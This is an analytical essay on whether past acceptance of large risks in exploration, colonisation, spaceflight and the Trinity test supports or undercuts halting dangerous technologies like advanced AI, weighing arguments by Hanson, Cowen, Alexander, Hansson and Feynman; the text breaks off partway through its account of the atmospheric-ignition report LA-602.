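# Does past acceptance of large risks in exploration and technology count against halting dangerous technologies?

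## The argument from past risks and its premises

The argument from past risk-taking is that earlier generations rightly accepted large risks, so people today may accept the risks of a new technology instead of halting it. Its examples include sailors who crossed oceans without charts, settlers who moved into unknown land, and physicists who built the first nuclear weapons. Many people died in these ventures, some of which also endangered bystanders. Most people now alive are nonetheless glad of the results, or have at least survived them. Opponents of halting a dangerous technology cite this record, and several writers have set out the argument at length in the dispute over artificial intelligence (AI).

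"Halt" can mean a moratorium or a ban. A moratorium is an agreed or imposed stop to an activity, for a fixed time or until the activity meets stated conditions, while a ban has no built-in end. The open letter of March 2023 asked AI laboratories to stop training their most powerful systems for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop voluntarily (quoted in Reason, 2023). A moratorium can turn into something close to a ban. *The possibility of an indefinite AI pause* gives the example of Germany, whose government declared a temporary moratorium on nuclear energy after the Fukushima accident of 2011 and later extended it. So a person who objects to a moratorium may be objecting to the ban they expect to follow.

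A global catastrophe is an event that kills or ruins a large part of humanity across the world. An existential catastrophe is human extinction, or a permanent loss of most of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed a fifth of all people would be a global catastrophe but not an existential one if the survivors recovered.

Expected loss is the probability of a harm multiplied by its size. Suppose a ship carries 200 people and has a 10% chance of sinking with everyone aboard. The expected loss is 0.1 × 200 = 20 deaths. An experiment with a one-in-a-million chance of killing all 8 billion people on Earth has an expected loss of 8,000 deaths, 400 times as many, even though the voyage is 100,000 times as likely to end in disaster. The size of a risk, measured this way, does not alone settle whether anyone should accept it. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson argues in *The Epistemology of Technological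 Risk* that it matters whether a person who hopes to earn a fortune exposes himself or somebody else to the danger, even where the expected loss is the same.

### The premises

Written out in full, the argument runs:

1. Earlier generations accepted large risks when they explored, settled and invented.
2. They were right to accept those risks.
3. The risk of the new technology is similar to theirs in the respects that matter.
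4. Therefore nobody should halt the new technology.

Hardly anyone disputes premise 1 as a general statement, though the size of the risks varied greatly. Premise 2 is a moral judgment, and "right" can mean either that the decision was sensible given what people knew at the time or only that things turned out well. The argument depends most on premise 3, which is easy to leave unstated.

The premises also fall short of the conclusion. If the ancestors were right to go ahead, and the new case is like theirs, then going ahead is permissible. But people may decline a risk they are permitted to take. The conclusion that we should not stop therefore needs a further premise, that a halt would do more harm than it would prevent.

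### Four versions of the argument

People who appeal to past risks make at least four different claims, and evidence for one can be useless for another.

The permission version holds that earlier generations were entitled to run such risks, so the present generation is too. *Fallacies of risk* (Hansson, 2004) lists ten errors common in public debates on risk, and the first, the "sheer size fallacy", closely resembles this version. This fallacy is to conclude that people should accept a risk because it is smaller than one they already accept. The conclusion does not follow, because people also consider what they gain from a risk and whether there is a safer way to get it. A sailor who accepts some danger of drowning has not agreed to a smaller danger of being poisoned by the ship's cook. To support the permission version, one would have to show that earlier generations were entitled to take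 their risks, because the people they endangered had consented and there was no safer way to get the same benefit, and that both conditions hold again now.

The argument from gratitude appeals to outcomes instead. It holds that because people today are glad somebody crossed the ocean, their descendants will be glad this generation went ahead with risky technologies. Matthew Barnett's *AI risks are not fundamentally unique* likens a pause on AI today to a pause on electricity in 1880, and the comparison is persuasive partly because few readers would want to give up electricity. The argument needs evidence that a risky venture brought benefits that would not have come later, or more safely, without it. But a good outcome is weak evidence of a good decision, since even a drunk driver can get home unharmed. The people who express gratitude are also those for whom the venture worked out, because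 those who died cannot give their view. If the risk-takers made a bad bet on the information they had and were lucky, gratitude for the result is no reason to repeat the bet.

The track-record version generalizes from earlier warnings and is harder to dismiss. The economist Robin Hanson sets it out in *This time is always different*. He argues that the last few centuries brought many huge changes, most of them unprecedented in some respect. Opponents often blocked a change in some large region for a time, he says, and on average those regions did badly. He grants that each change probably carried some risk of huge losses, but concludes that anyone who wants to block the next one should give concrete reasons to expect it to be unusually bad.

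An argument from a track record needs a count of cases, and Hanson's essay does not give one. The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* made a partial count by looking for false positives, cases where a government regulated as a precaution and the regulation later turned out to be unnecessary. According to Irish Environment, the agency's researchers examined 88 alleged false alarms and confirmed only four: US swine flu, saccharin, food irradiation and Southern corn leaf blight. In about 30 cases the evidence showed a real risk that had gone unaddressed. In the rest, the risk was still uncertain or the original claim had defined it badly. A critique on the Cambridge Network's site objects that the definition kept the number low, because a case could count as a false alarm only if a regulator had acted and the researchers had high confidence that the risk was small.

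That objection seems fair. Most of the other cases in the agency's reports are warnings that officials ignored, so the collection cannot show what share of all warnings come true. The count does weaken the casual claim that alarms about technology nearly always prove false. It barely affects Hanson's claim about blocked regions, because even when a warning is correct, a halt can do more harm than it prevents.

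A warning that disaster might come at a particular step is not refuted when that step passes safely. Scott Alexander, a psychiatrist who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, illustrates this with a hypothetical case in an episode of the Astral Codex Ten Podcast (2024). A doctor warns a patient that 100 mg of an experimental drug might be unsafe, but the patient takes it and is fine. The same thing happens at 250 mg and 500 mg, and the patient begins to mock the doctor. Then the patient takes 1,000 mg and dies. Repeated safe outcomes can still be evidence that a forecaster overestimates the risk. If a forecaster puts the chance of disaster at 10% on each of twenty independent occasions and nothing happens, the forecaster should probably lower the estimate, because such a run would have only about a 12% chance if the estimate were right. Vague warnings can't be checked this way, which is a reason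 to ask for numbers.

The inevitability version holds that trying to halt a dangerous technology is futile because nobody has ever stopped one. A single counterexample would refute that claim, and there are candidates. In the 1970s, for example, biologists halted certain experiments with recombinant DNA (genetic material joined together from different organisms) and later resumed them under safety rules. It is more defensible to claim that this particular technology is too valuable, and too easy to pursue in many places, for a halt to hold. Supporting that claim would require comparing the incentives and means of enforcement with those in cases where restraint worked. Even if a halt would be futile, that would show at most that it is the wrong remedy, not that the risk is acceptable.

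The claim that technology can't be stopped is also hard to reconcile with the track record, because Hanson's evidence about what is lost by blocking technologies comes from cases where people did block them. A writer can hold both views by arguing that regional halts succeed and global ones fail, but then the regional cases give only indirect evidence about what the world would lose from a global halt.

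### Unforeseeable change as a reason to go ahead

All four versions can appear in a single text. In March 2023 the economist Tyler Cowen published *Existential risk, AI, and the inevitable turn in human history* on his blog Marginal Revolution. He begins by observing that most living Americans have known only relative safety and have not lived through truly radical technological change, which he says AI is about to bring. He then turns to the printing press, which made the scientific and industrial revolutions possible but also spread the writings of Lenin, Hitler and Mao. He adds that it might also be blamed for the religious wars of the 17th century. He makes the gratitude version of the argument when he says that anyone replaying world history would still choose to have the press.

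He next argues that when people first used fire, fossil fuels or printing, nobody had any real idea of what would follow, and that nobody now can foresee the longer-term results of AI. He therefore recommends "radical agnosticism" and considers every specific scenario unlikely, including human extinction. He adds that destruction is easier to describe than a coherent future, so people who argue about the subject for long enough talk themselves into pessimism. He does support work on alignment, the effort to make AI systems pursue the aims people intend, and has funded some of it.

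Cowen anticipates the objection that no one would board a plane with radical uncertainty about whether it could land. He answers that staying on the ground is not an option. He argues that the calm of recent decades is ending anyway, that international cooperation on a halt is unrealistic, and that a country that waits may find that China has set the terms. In his view, the remaining choice is whether people get something in return for the upheaval, so "we should take the plunge".

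In *MR Tries The Safe Uncertainty Fallacy*, Alexander replies to the step about knowledge. The fallacy is to conclude that a situation will be fine because it is completely uncertain. He asks the reader to imagine that astronomers spot a hundred-mile-long alien starship on its way to Earth. Nobody could predict what would happen next, and that uncertainty would not be reassuring. He then tries three ways of repairing the argument.

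One repair appeals to base rates, the frequency of an outcome in similar past cases. People have made perhaps a hundred major inventions since the beginning of agriculture, and none has killed humanity, so the next one probably won't either. Alexander answers with a rival base rate. By his rough count, a more intelligent species has arisen from an earlier human-like one about a dozen times, and each time it wiped out its predecessor. He uses this figure only to illustrate his point that each side can pick a class of past events that suits it, and that somebody then has to argue for one class over the other.

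Another way to repair the argument is to count scenarios, so that if extinction is one of a hundred possible futures, its chance is 1%. But the number of scenarios depends on how finely one divides the possibilities, and the scenarios need not be equally likely. The last way is to treat extinction as having zero probability until somebody proves otherwise. Alexander compares this with early assurances that there was "no evidence" of human-to-human spread of the new coronavirus, made before anyone had studied the question.

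Alexander is right on the narrow point that ignorance of the outcome does not support a forecast of safety. It does not support a forecast of benefit either, which is a problem for the essay's forecast that the good from AI will considerably outweigh the bad. His own rule, that total uncertainty about a statement means a probability of 50%, is shakier, because that figure depends on how one words the statement, much as the 1% depended on how one divided up the possible futures. He accepts that his estimate of a 33% chance that AI causes human extinction has to rest on specific arguments. He also does not address the claim that no calm alternative exists. That claim does not depend on the safe uncertainty fallacy, and answering it requires evidence from past attempts to halt technologies.

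Grace (2022), in *Let's think about slowing down AI*, urged people who fear that someone will build a catastrophic machine to consider preventing it from being built, at least while the danger remains unclear. Writers on her side respond by citing past restraint, such as the pause on recombinant DNA, as proof that societies can decline or delay a technology that somebody wanted. These precedents are limited in the same way as the voyages and the printing press. A successful halt in one field shows that halting is possible, but not that it was wise there or would work elsewhere.

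### How to test an analogy

Both sides argue by analogy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of such an argument. Two things are known to be similar in certain respects, and the first has some further feature, so the second probably has it too. Here the first thing is a past venture, the second is the new technology, and the further feature is that people were right to go ahead. Such an argument can support its conclusion but cannot guarantee it. Gentner (2025), in *Analogy*, adds that the inference must not contradict what people already know about the new case.

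To test the analogy, one lists the features that the two cases share and those they do not, then asks whether each bears on the conclusion. Counting the similarities is not enough, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with swans and line segments. "Has the same colour as" among swans obeys the same logical rules as "has the same length as" among lines, but nobody should infer that lines of equal length gather in groups because swans of the same colour do. The philosopher Mary Hesse proposed a stricter condition, under which an analogy fails if the new case is known to lack the essential properties or causes at work in the old one.

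Applied to the printing press and advanced AI, the list might begin like this:

| Feature | Printing press | Advanced AI | Does it bear on a halt? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unforeseeable effects | Yes | Probably | Little, since surprises can be good or bad |
| Large benefits | Known in hindsight | Expected | Yes, since a halt delays or forgoes them |
| Worst harm in question | Wars and tyrannies that humanity survived | Extinction, if the pessimists are right | Yes, since only survivors can correct a mistake |
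| Time in which to respond | Well over a century from Gutenberg to the wars of the 17th century | Disputed | Yes, since slow harm leaves room for new rules |

Hanson would object that critics of a new technology can always find some respect in which it is unprecedented. He is right that novelty by itself proves nothing. Whether a precedent applies depends on why the earlier venture was acceptable, or at least survivable. If the printing press did no worse than it did because its harms came slowly and left most people alive to respond, then the precedent doesn't cover a technology without those two properties, even if it resembles the press in other ways. If the press would have been worth having even at a much faster pace, then a new technology's speed is irrelevant too, and anyone arguing for a halt needs a different reason.

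## Migration, seafaring and spaceflight: how large the risks were and who bore them

The permission version of the argument works only if travellers knew roughly what they faced and agreed to face it. Some did, but others were fleeing hunger or sailing under orders, and slave traders carried millions across the Atlantic in chains. The heaviest losses of the age of exploration fell on people who had never left home. The evidence is also uneven. The Dutch East India Company kept pay accounts for its sailors, while everything known about the earliest sea crossings comes from archaeology, genetics and computer models.

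### Settling Australia and New Guinea

During the last ice age, when the sea was lower, Australia, Tasmania and New Guinea formed one continent, which archaeologists call Sahul. No land bridge connected it to Asia, so the first people to arrive had to travel from island to island through what is now eastern Indonesia, with at least one crossing of nearly 100 km. *Genomic evidence supports the “long chronology” for the peopling of Sahul* (Gandini, Almeida and colleagues, 2025) dates their arrival to about 60,000 years ago, based on 2,456 mitochondrial genomes (DNA inherited through the mother). Other researchers favour 47,000 to 51,000 years ago.

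To estimate how hard the crossings were, Bird, Condie and colleagues (2019), in *Early human settlement of Sahul was not an accident*, simulated them from 17 departure points. In one set of runs they launched 541,500 drifting rafts from each point, spread over all days of the year. They gave each raft four days to reach land, because people without drinking water under a tropical sun seldom last much longer. In another set the crews picked a good week and paddled towards their target at half a knot, much slower than walking pace. The shares of rafts that completed the last leg to Sahul, which vary with the departure point, were:

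| Last crossing to Sahul | Northern route (to New Guinea) | Southern route (to northwestern Australia) |
|---|---|---|
| Drifting, any time of year | 0.7–25.1% | 0–11.2% |
| Good week, slow paddling | 12.9–89.0% | 25.2–52.6% |

Most of the improvement came from timing. At one northern site, with a crossing of about 90 km, a quarter of the rafts that set off at random arrived. In the best weeks 82.6% arrived without paddling, and gentle paddling raised the share above 90% and cut the trip to three days. The crossing was still dangerous under those conditions, but people living on those coasts could have learned the seasons, and on the northern route they could see the next island for the whole voyage.

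The southern route was harder. The land ahead could not be seen from the shore of Timor, though it was visible from high ground within 10 km of the coast. Even in the best weather, a crew needed three or four days at sea for a better than even chance of reaching land. Bird and colleagues think the northern route more likely for these reasons. But Gandini and colleagues attribute about 64% of the older maternal lineages in Australia to people who came by the southern route, though they warn that the estimate is rough. If it is right, many of the founders made the harder crossing.

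These percentages are not survival rates, because a raft that missed its target may have drifted home or landed somewhere else, and the simulations leave out deaths on board. The results do make accidental settlement look unlikely. Bird and colleagues found that the chance of reaching Sahul by drift stayed below 5% unless storms or floods swept at least 40 adults off an island every 20 years or so. *Palaeolithic voyage for invisible islands beyond the horizon* describes a growing consensus that people went on purpose, although it also cites a dissenting view.

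Reaching the continent was only part of the danger, since a small settlement can die out. In *Minimum founding populations for the first peopling of Sahul* (2019), the ecologist Corey Bradshaw and ten co-authors modelled a founding population by age, with random variation in births and deaths, and ran the model 10,000 times. They counted a population as nearly extinct once it fell below 50 people, or below 25 women. The chance of that happening within 100 generations (about 2,800 years) fell as the number of founders rose, levelling off at around 10% with 1,300 to 1,550 founders. Groups of about 130 arriving at intervals over 700 to 900 years did about as well, so the founders need not have come together.

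Nobody knows how many people came, so the 10% is not a measurement of the risk they ran. It depends heavily on survival rates borrowed from recent hunter-gatherers. It also doesn't independently support the drift study, which uses the figure of 1,300 founders and shares four authors with the study that produced the 10%. Any settlements that failed early would probably have left no trace, creating survivorship bias in the evidence.

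We can't know whether each traveller chose to go, though the children certainly didn't. A failed voyage killed the people in the boat, and a failed settlement would have ended one community while its relatives lived on in the islands the settlers had left. Sahul had no earlier inhabitants for the settlers to harm.

### Polynesian voyages

Polynesians also settled islands that were mostly empty, but the distances were far greater. The Lapita people, ancestors of the Polynesians, began moving east from the islands near New Guinea about 3,000 years ago. Avis (2010), in *Computer model of the exploration of western Oceania*, simulated that stage with real wind and current data and found that either drifting or sailing downwind could explain how the Lapita people discovered every island group they reached.

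That result doesn't apply to the rest of the Pacific. In 1956 the historian Andrew Sharp argued that castaways settled Polynesia by accident. Levison, Ward and Webb tested the idea in *The Settlement of Polynesia* (1973) by simulating tens of thousands of drifting canoes on a computer. Drift could not explain the long crossings to Hawaii, New Zealand and Easter Island, so people must have sailed there deliberately.

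Deliberate sailing made the voyages feasible, but luck with the weather still mattered a great deal. *Using seafaring simulations and shortest-hop trajectories to model the prehistoric colonization* found that success rates varied greatly with the season and with El Niño, the periodic warming of the Pacific that changes its winds. Crews from the Marquesas or the Society Islands could reach both Hawaii and New Zealand. Such simulations probably make the voyages look safer than they were. *Estimated energetic demands of thermoregulation during ancient canoe passages* simulated trips from Tahiti using the sailing performance of a modern replica canoe, which the researchers call a generous assumption because the original vessels were probably much less capable.

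The archaeologist Geoffrey Irwin argued in *The Prehistoric Exploration and Colonisation of the Pacific* (1992) that Pacific sailors reduced the danger by exploring into the prevailing wind. A crew that found nothing could then sail home with the wind behind it. If Irwin is right, the explorers accepted large risks but worked hard to reduce them, so their voyages are a poor precedent for going ahead without safeguards.

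Some voyagers may have had little choice. The University of Auckland's *Settling of East Polynesia earlier and likely connected to prolonged drought* (2020) describes evidence from lake sediments in the southern Cook Islands that people arrived one to three centuries earlier than archaeologists had thought. The voyage crossed 800 to 1,200 km of open sea. A family on a drought-stricken island was choosing between that voyage and hunger, so its decision to sail is weak evidence of what risks people with food and time should accept. The article also quotes the archaeologist Melinda Allen's view that settlement was a process and not a string of hasty departures, so drought was probably one pressure among several.

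By the time Europeans arrived, the Polynesian settlers of Pitcairn and Henderson islands had left or died out. People elsewhere in Polynesia survived because the risks to each island were largely independent.

### Sailors and colonists

Ferdinand Magellan left Spain in 1519 with five ships and between 237 and about 270 men, depending on the count. Three years later one ship, the *Victoria*, completed the first voyage round the world with 18 of them aboard. In all, roughly a third of the men survived. About 55 had deserted with another ship and sailed home in 1521, the Portuguese had captured and later released a dozen or so of the *Victoria*'s crew, and a handful of others eventually got back.

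Magellan's crew were volunteers in the sense that they signed on for wages, but Antonio Pigafetta, who sailed with him and wrote the best-known account, says that Magellan concealed his intended route so that nobody would frighten them with its dangers. Magellan himself didn't know how wide the Pacific was. The crossing took more than three months, without fresh food, and scurvy killed many of the men. Juan Sebastián Elcano, who commanded the *Victoria* on the way home, is a better example of informed acceptance. He knew what such a voyage involved when he joined a second expedition in 1525, and he died in the Pacific the following year.

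The Dutch East India Company made the voyage to Asia routine business. CLARIAH's *Dutch-Asiatic Shipping in the 17th and 18th centuries*, the digital edition of a standard reference work, lists over 4,700 voyages out and over 3,400 back. Shipwrecks explain only part of the difference, since many ships stayed in Asia to trade. Bruijn, Gaastra and Schöffer, who compiled the original, estimate that nearly a million people sailed out and only about one in three returned. Some of the rest settled in Asia, but many more died there, and others died at sea.

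Deaths on board were a normal part of the trade. About 9% of the crews of Danish ships sailing to China between 1732 and 1752 died on the voyage, and Dutch ships lost a larger share of their crews in comparable years. Even near the end of the century, men on the Danish ships died at five to ten times the rate of people in Denmark.

The company had good information about the danger, because the clerks who kept its pay accounts had to record each death in order to settle the man's wages. *Scheepsvolk* (Gaastra 2010), a lecture, uses a database of 770,000 such accounts from eighteenth-century voyages. The shareholders, who did not go to sea, took most of the profit. Recruits knew less about the danger than the company did, and often had few alternatives. Lodging-house keepers, whom the Dutch called "soul-sellers", took in penniless men, ran up debts in their names, signed them on with the company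 and collected the debt from their future pay. A man in that position accepted the risk, but his agreement is weak evidence that the risk was worth taking.

Other passengers had no say. Slave traders forced about 12.5 million Africans onto ships bound across the Atlantic, according to the SlaveVoyages database, and about 1.8 million of them, or one in seven, died on the way.

Only 38 of the 104 English men and boys who founded Jamestown, Virginia, in May 1607 were alive the following January. About 60 of the settlement's 240 to 300 people survived the "starving time" in the winter of 1609–10. The first colonists could have known that an earlier English settlement at Roanoke had vanished, but they could hardly have predicted the mixture of disease, hunger and war that killed so many of them. Their backers in London soon knew the death rate and kept recruiting. Between 1619 and early 1622 the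 Virginia Company sent roughly 3,500 more people to a colony of about 700, yet only about 1,240 were living there in March 1622. A few of the others had gone home, but most had died.

Some of those later arrivals had refused to go. In 1620 the English Privy Council authorised officials to ship poor children from London to Virginia against their will. If the colony failed, the investors would lose money and the colonists would die. The Powhatan people lost their land when it succeeded.

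### The Americas after 1492

The largest loss connected with exploration was the collapse of the indigenous population of the Americas. Koch, Brierley, Maslin and Lewis combined 119 published regional estimates in *Earth system impacts of the European arrival and Great Dying in the Americas after 1492* (2019) and put the 1492 population at about 60 million, with a middle range of 45 to 78 million. They estimate that it had fallen by about 90% by 1600, a loss of some 55 million people, or around a tenth of humanity.

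Estimates of the starting population vary more than tenfold, so estimates of the loss also vary widely. For the whole hemisphere, the anthropologist Alfred Kroeber estimated 8.4 million in 1939, Henry Dobyns estimated 90 to 112.5 million in 1966, and the geographer William Denevan estimated about 54 million in 1992.

Dobyns's method shows why the range is so wide. He took the lowest population each region later reached, about 4.5 million in all, and assumed that disease had reduced the original number by a factor of 20 or 25, which gave him a total of 90 million or 112.5 million. The result depends almost entirely on the assumed rate of decline, which is itself something historians want to find out. David Henige attacked such calculations in *Numbers from Nowhere* (1998) for extracting precise totals from unreliable sources.

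Genetic evidence points to a collapse but doesn't settle its size. O'Fallon and Fehren-Schmitz (2011) inferred from mitochondrial DNA that the breeding population of women fell by about half around the time of contact. The breeding population, in this technical sense, need not shrink in proportion to the total population, so the finding is compatible with much larger losses. Few scholars now defend Kroeber's total. A loss in the tens of millions is likely, but the figure of 55 million is best treated as the middle of a wide range.

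Historians also dispute how much of this was an accident. The older account attributes nearly all of it to smallpox, measles and other infections to which Americans had no immunity. No European in 1492 could have predicted those epidemics, because nobody understood how infection worked. But on Hispaniola, where Columbus founded his first colony, the decline began well before the first recorded smallpox epidemic, which reached the island in late 1518. Spanish officials counted about 60,000 native people there in 1508 and about 26,000 in 1514. Andrés Reséndez argues in *The Other Slavery* (2016) that forced labour in the mines and fields caused a large share of the deaths there and made later epidemics deadlier.

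The colonists' ignorance therefore excuses the first contact more than it excuses what followed. In 1511 the friar Antonio de Montesinos told the settlers of Hispaniola in a sermon that they were working the islanders to death. The settlers could see the deaths and had the power to stop the forced labour, but most continued it.

A defender of exploration can reply that contact between the hemispheres was inevitable and that even well-behaved visitors would have brought smallpox. That is probably true, although people who are free, fed and housed survive epidemics at higher rates. The permission version of the argument still has a problem, because those who sailed in 1492 risked three ships and about 90 men, while the people who suffered the worst consequences had no warning, no say in the decision and hardly any of the profit.

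### Astronauts

Spaceflight comes closest to a risk that informed adults accept for themselves. Astronauts are trained professionals who can refuse to fly, although the people in charge badly misjudged the odds. Astronauts also bear nearly all the danger, apart from falling debris and the possibility, feared during the Apollo programme, that crews would bring back lunar microbes.

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart in January 1986, killing its crew of seven. A presidential commission chaired by William Rogers investigated, and the physicist Richard Feynman wrote an appendix to its report, *Personal Observations on Reliability of Shuttle*. He compared estimates within NASA of the chance of losing a shuttle and its crew on a given flight, which ranged from roughly 1 in 100 among working engineers to 1 in 100,000 among managers. Feynman pointed out that the managers' figure meant NASA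 could launch a shuttle every day for 300 years and expect to lose only one.

He checked that figure against the record of earlier rockets. Of nearly 2,900 solid-fuel rocket flights, 121 had failed, or about 1 in 25. Leaving out the early flights of new designs might bring this to 1 in 50, and careful selection and inspection of parts might get it below 1 in 100. He doubted that anyone could reach 1 in 1,000 with the technology of the time. For the shuttle's main engines, the manufacturer's engineers estimated the chance of failure at 1 in 10,000, NASA's own engineers at 1 in 300, and management again at 1 in 100,000.

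The later record supports the engineers. The shuttles flew 135 missions by 2011, and two killed their crews: Challenger in 1986 and Columbia in 2003. If the risk had been 1 in 100 on every flight, the chance of two or more losses would have been about 39%. At 1 in 100,000, it would have been about one in a million.

Feynman traced part of the error to a small-scale version of the argument from past risk-taking. Hot gas had eroded the rubber seals in the booster rockets on earlier flights. Because the shuttles had come back safely, officials took this as evidence that the erosion was acceptable. On one flight, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal failed in tests, and officials described this as a safety factor of three. Feynman argued that there was no safety margin, because the designers had not intended the seals to erode at all. He compared the seals to a beam in a new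 bridge that cracks a third of the way through under a normal load.

He relied on experience for his own estimates, but he objected that NASA counted the safe landings and ignored the damage. We can likewise ask whether any technology with a clean record has worked as its designers expected or has only avoided disaster.

Giving people false odds also undermines their consent to a risk. Christa McAuliffe, a schoolteacher, was aboard Challenger as part of a NASA programme to fly ordinary citizens. Feynman wrote that test pilots and astronauts should know their risks, and objected that NASA had encouraged members of the public to fly as if the shuttle were as safe as an airliner. He thought McAuliffe understood the danger better than NASA's managers did. But the crew did not know that, the night before the launch, engineers at the company that built the boosters had argued against flying in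 such cold weather.

In *Safe Is Not an Option* (2013), the aerospace engineer Rand Simberg accepts that spaceflight is dangerous but argues that NASA has become too cautious. He says people have always died opening frontiers, and that an agency which puts the crew's survival above every other aim is treating its missions as unimportant. He thinks informed adults should be free to take large risks for a goal they value. NASA had to weigh crew safety against a mission's value when the Hubble Space Telescope needed repairs. It cancelled a repair mission in 2004 because of the danger to the crew, but later reversed that decision, and astronauts made the repairs in 2009.

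Simberg's argument is good when the volunteers know the odds. We let people climb Everest, and repairing a great observatory is at least as good a reason to risk one's life. Losing a crew also affects other people, but through expense and delay, as when NASA grounded the shuttle for more than two and a half years after Challenger. His argument does not extend to risks that fall on bystanders.

American law on commercial spaceflight limits the risk to bystanders much more strictly than the risk to passengers. A company may fly paying passengers if it tells them in writing about the risks, including that the government has not certified the vehicle as safe, and they consent in writing. For the public on the ground, federal rules cap the chance that a launch kills or seriously injures any one person at 1 in a million. A passenger may legally accept a risk like the shuttle's, which is about 10,000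 times the limit for a bystander.

### When may some people endanger others?

A rule against exposing other people to danger without their consent would, taken literally, forbid almost everything. A driver endangers every pedestrian on the route, and someone who lights a stove slightly raises the chance of a fire next door. The philosopher Robert Nozick raised the difficulty in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974). If people have a right not to be killed, it is hard to say how small a probability of killing them would respect that right. Forbidding any action that might kill someone would stop ordinary life, and any cut-off looks arbitrary.

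A rule that allows any risk whose total expected benefit exceeds its total expected loss would permit too much. Suppose a factory would save each of a million city residents 10 dollars a year, or 10 million dollars in total, and give one nearby villager a 10% yearly chance of dying. Regulators value each expected death at less than 100 million dollars, so they would value the villager's risk at less than 10 million. The rule would therefore allow the factory, even though the villager bears the risk and the city residents get the savings. The Dutch shareholders could have defended their voyages with a similar calculation.

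Hansson rejects both rules. In *Informed Consent out of Context* (2006), he argues that individual consent works in medicine because a doctor can ask the one patient concerned. A bridge or a power station affects a large, ill-defined group, and giving each member a veto would make such projects impossible. His alternative, set out in *Ethical Criteria of Risk Acceptance* (2003), keeps the presumption that everyone has a right not to be put at risk by others. Even if the benefits to other people outweigh the risk, that right can be overridden only if the exposure is part of a fair social system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person exposed.

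In traffic, each driver endangers others, but nearly everyone gains from being able to travel and from goods that arrive by road. People can accept this danger in exchange for the same freedom, provided that the rules limit it and do not concentrate it on one group. Drivers then do not need the consent of each pedestrian. A factory that poisons one village to benefit a distant city does not meet these conditions, even if the total gains are large.

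Hansson's answer deals with the paralysis objection but leaves hard questions open. "Fair" and "advantage" both need a standard of comparison. A villager may be better off with a dangerous factory than with no industry, yet worse off than with the same factory fitted with a proper filter. Somebody also has to judge whether the system is fair, and the people who profit from a risk are poorly placed to do so. Children and future generations can't take part in the bargain, although they may gain or lose the most.

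The first settlers of Sahul and Polynesia probably meet this standard, because the travellers and their families faced most of the danger and got the new land. The Dutch company's treatment of its crews falls well short of it, and the conquest of the Americas fails it completely. A new technology that endangers people everywhere could in principle meet it, if those people also benefited and had some way to reduce the risk or leave a bad arrangement. Its defenders would have to show that those conditions hold, which they can't do by citing sailors who chose to board a ship.

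## The Trinity test and the fear of igniting the atmosphere

In 1942 the physicists planning the first atomic bomb had to ask whether their work might kill everyone on Earth, a question nobody had to ask about sailing west in 1492. An atomic bomb releases energy by fission, the splitting of heavy nuclei such as uranium. They wondered whether the heat would start fusion, the joining of light nuclei, in the surrounding air. If fusion in each layer of air heated the next layer enough to start fusion there too, the reaction would spread around the planet.

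The scientists went ahead, and the first atomic bomb exploded in the New Mexico desert on 16 July 1945, in a test J. Robert Oppenheimer had named Trinity. Some people remember the test as a gamble with every life on Earth, and others as a case of scientists who checked the risk first.

### Teller's question

In July 1942 Oppenheimer, soon to become director of the Los Alamos laboratory, met a small group of theorists at Berkeley. *The earliest DT nuclear fusion discoveries* (2023) lists Hans Bethe, Edward Teller and Emil Konopinski among those present. They were discussing a hydrogen bomb, in which a fission bomb would set off fusion in deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen. Teller asked whether fusion could also be set off in the nitrogen in the air. In a 1991 interview printed in Horgan's *Bethe, Teller, Trinity and the End of Earth*, Bethe recalled that the idea "caused great excitement".

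Oppenheimer took a train to Michigan to tell Arthur Compton, the physicist who ran the project's Chicago laboratory and was then his superior. Bethe and *Manhattan Project astrophysics* (Wiescher and Langanke, 2024) date the visit to 1942, which fits the Berkeley meeting better than the July 1943 date given by Nautilus. Compton wrote in his memoir, *Atomic Quest* (1956), that the two men agreed the question needed more study. Work on the bomb continued in the meantime.

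Bethe had by then made a first estimate. He found it "incredibly unlikely" that two nitrogen nuclei would get close enough to fuse, because both carry a positive charge and repel each other strongly. He said this soon convinced Teller and Oppenheimer. Teller later had Konopinski work through the problem in more detail at Los Alamos. In March 1943 Oppenheimer was still asking about the chances of starting thermonuclear reactions, in a handwritten list of questions that *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (Carr, 2021) reproduces. He may have meant reactions in the air, or only in the hydrogen bomb.

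By the night of the test the danger had become a joke, and Enrico Fermi offered to take bets on whether the bomb would set the atmosphere on fire. General Leslie Groves, who commanded the project, was annoyed at the time and later decided that the joke had calmed people's nerves. But James Conant, who chaired the National Defense Research Committee, wrote that the flash was so large and lasted so long that he first thought the atmosphere had caught fire.

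### What the physicists had calculated by July 1945

The best-known analysis is a Los Alamos report, *Ignition of the Atmosphere with Nuclear Bombs* (LA-602), by Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin. It is dated 14 August 1946, 13 months after the Trinity test, when the United States had already set off five nuclear explosions. Popular accounts nevertheless often present it as the calculation that cleared the way for Trinity.

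So in July 1945 the case for safety still rested on Bethe's 1942 estimate and Konopinski's calculation. Later documents mention an unpublished 1943 report by Konopinski and Teller, which may be the calculation Bethe had in mind. Bethe told Horgan that the matter had been "absolutely clear" before the test. Wiescher and Langanke are more guarded, pointing out that nobody had yet measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so ignition could not be called impossible.

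Teller wrote to Fermi in October 1945 that the risk had been greater at the first test, because the conclusions then depended on longer extrapolations from known facts. He was trying to persuade Fermi that a hydrogen bomb would not ignite the air, so he had a reason to exaggerate the contrast. Still, the physicists probably had the main argument in 1945 but lacked good data for it. We don't know what safety margin they had found, and we can't infer it from the figures in LA-602.

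### The argument of LA-602

The three physicists reasoned that the fire could spread only if each newly heated region of air produced more energy than it lost. They then looked for the most dangerous reaction and, wherever they were uncertain, chose the more alarming assumption.

Nitrogen makes up most of the air, and its nuclei break up more easily than those of oxygen. The reaction scientists feared most fuses two nitrogen-14 nuclei into magnesium-24 and an alpha particle (a helium nucleus). It releases 17.7 million electronvolts (MeV), compared with about 200 MeV for the fission of one uranium nucleus. Two nitrogen nuclei can also react in ways that release less energy, but the report's calculations use 17.7 MeV for every reaction.

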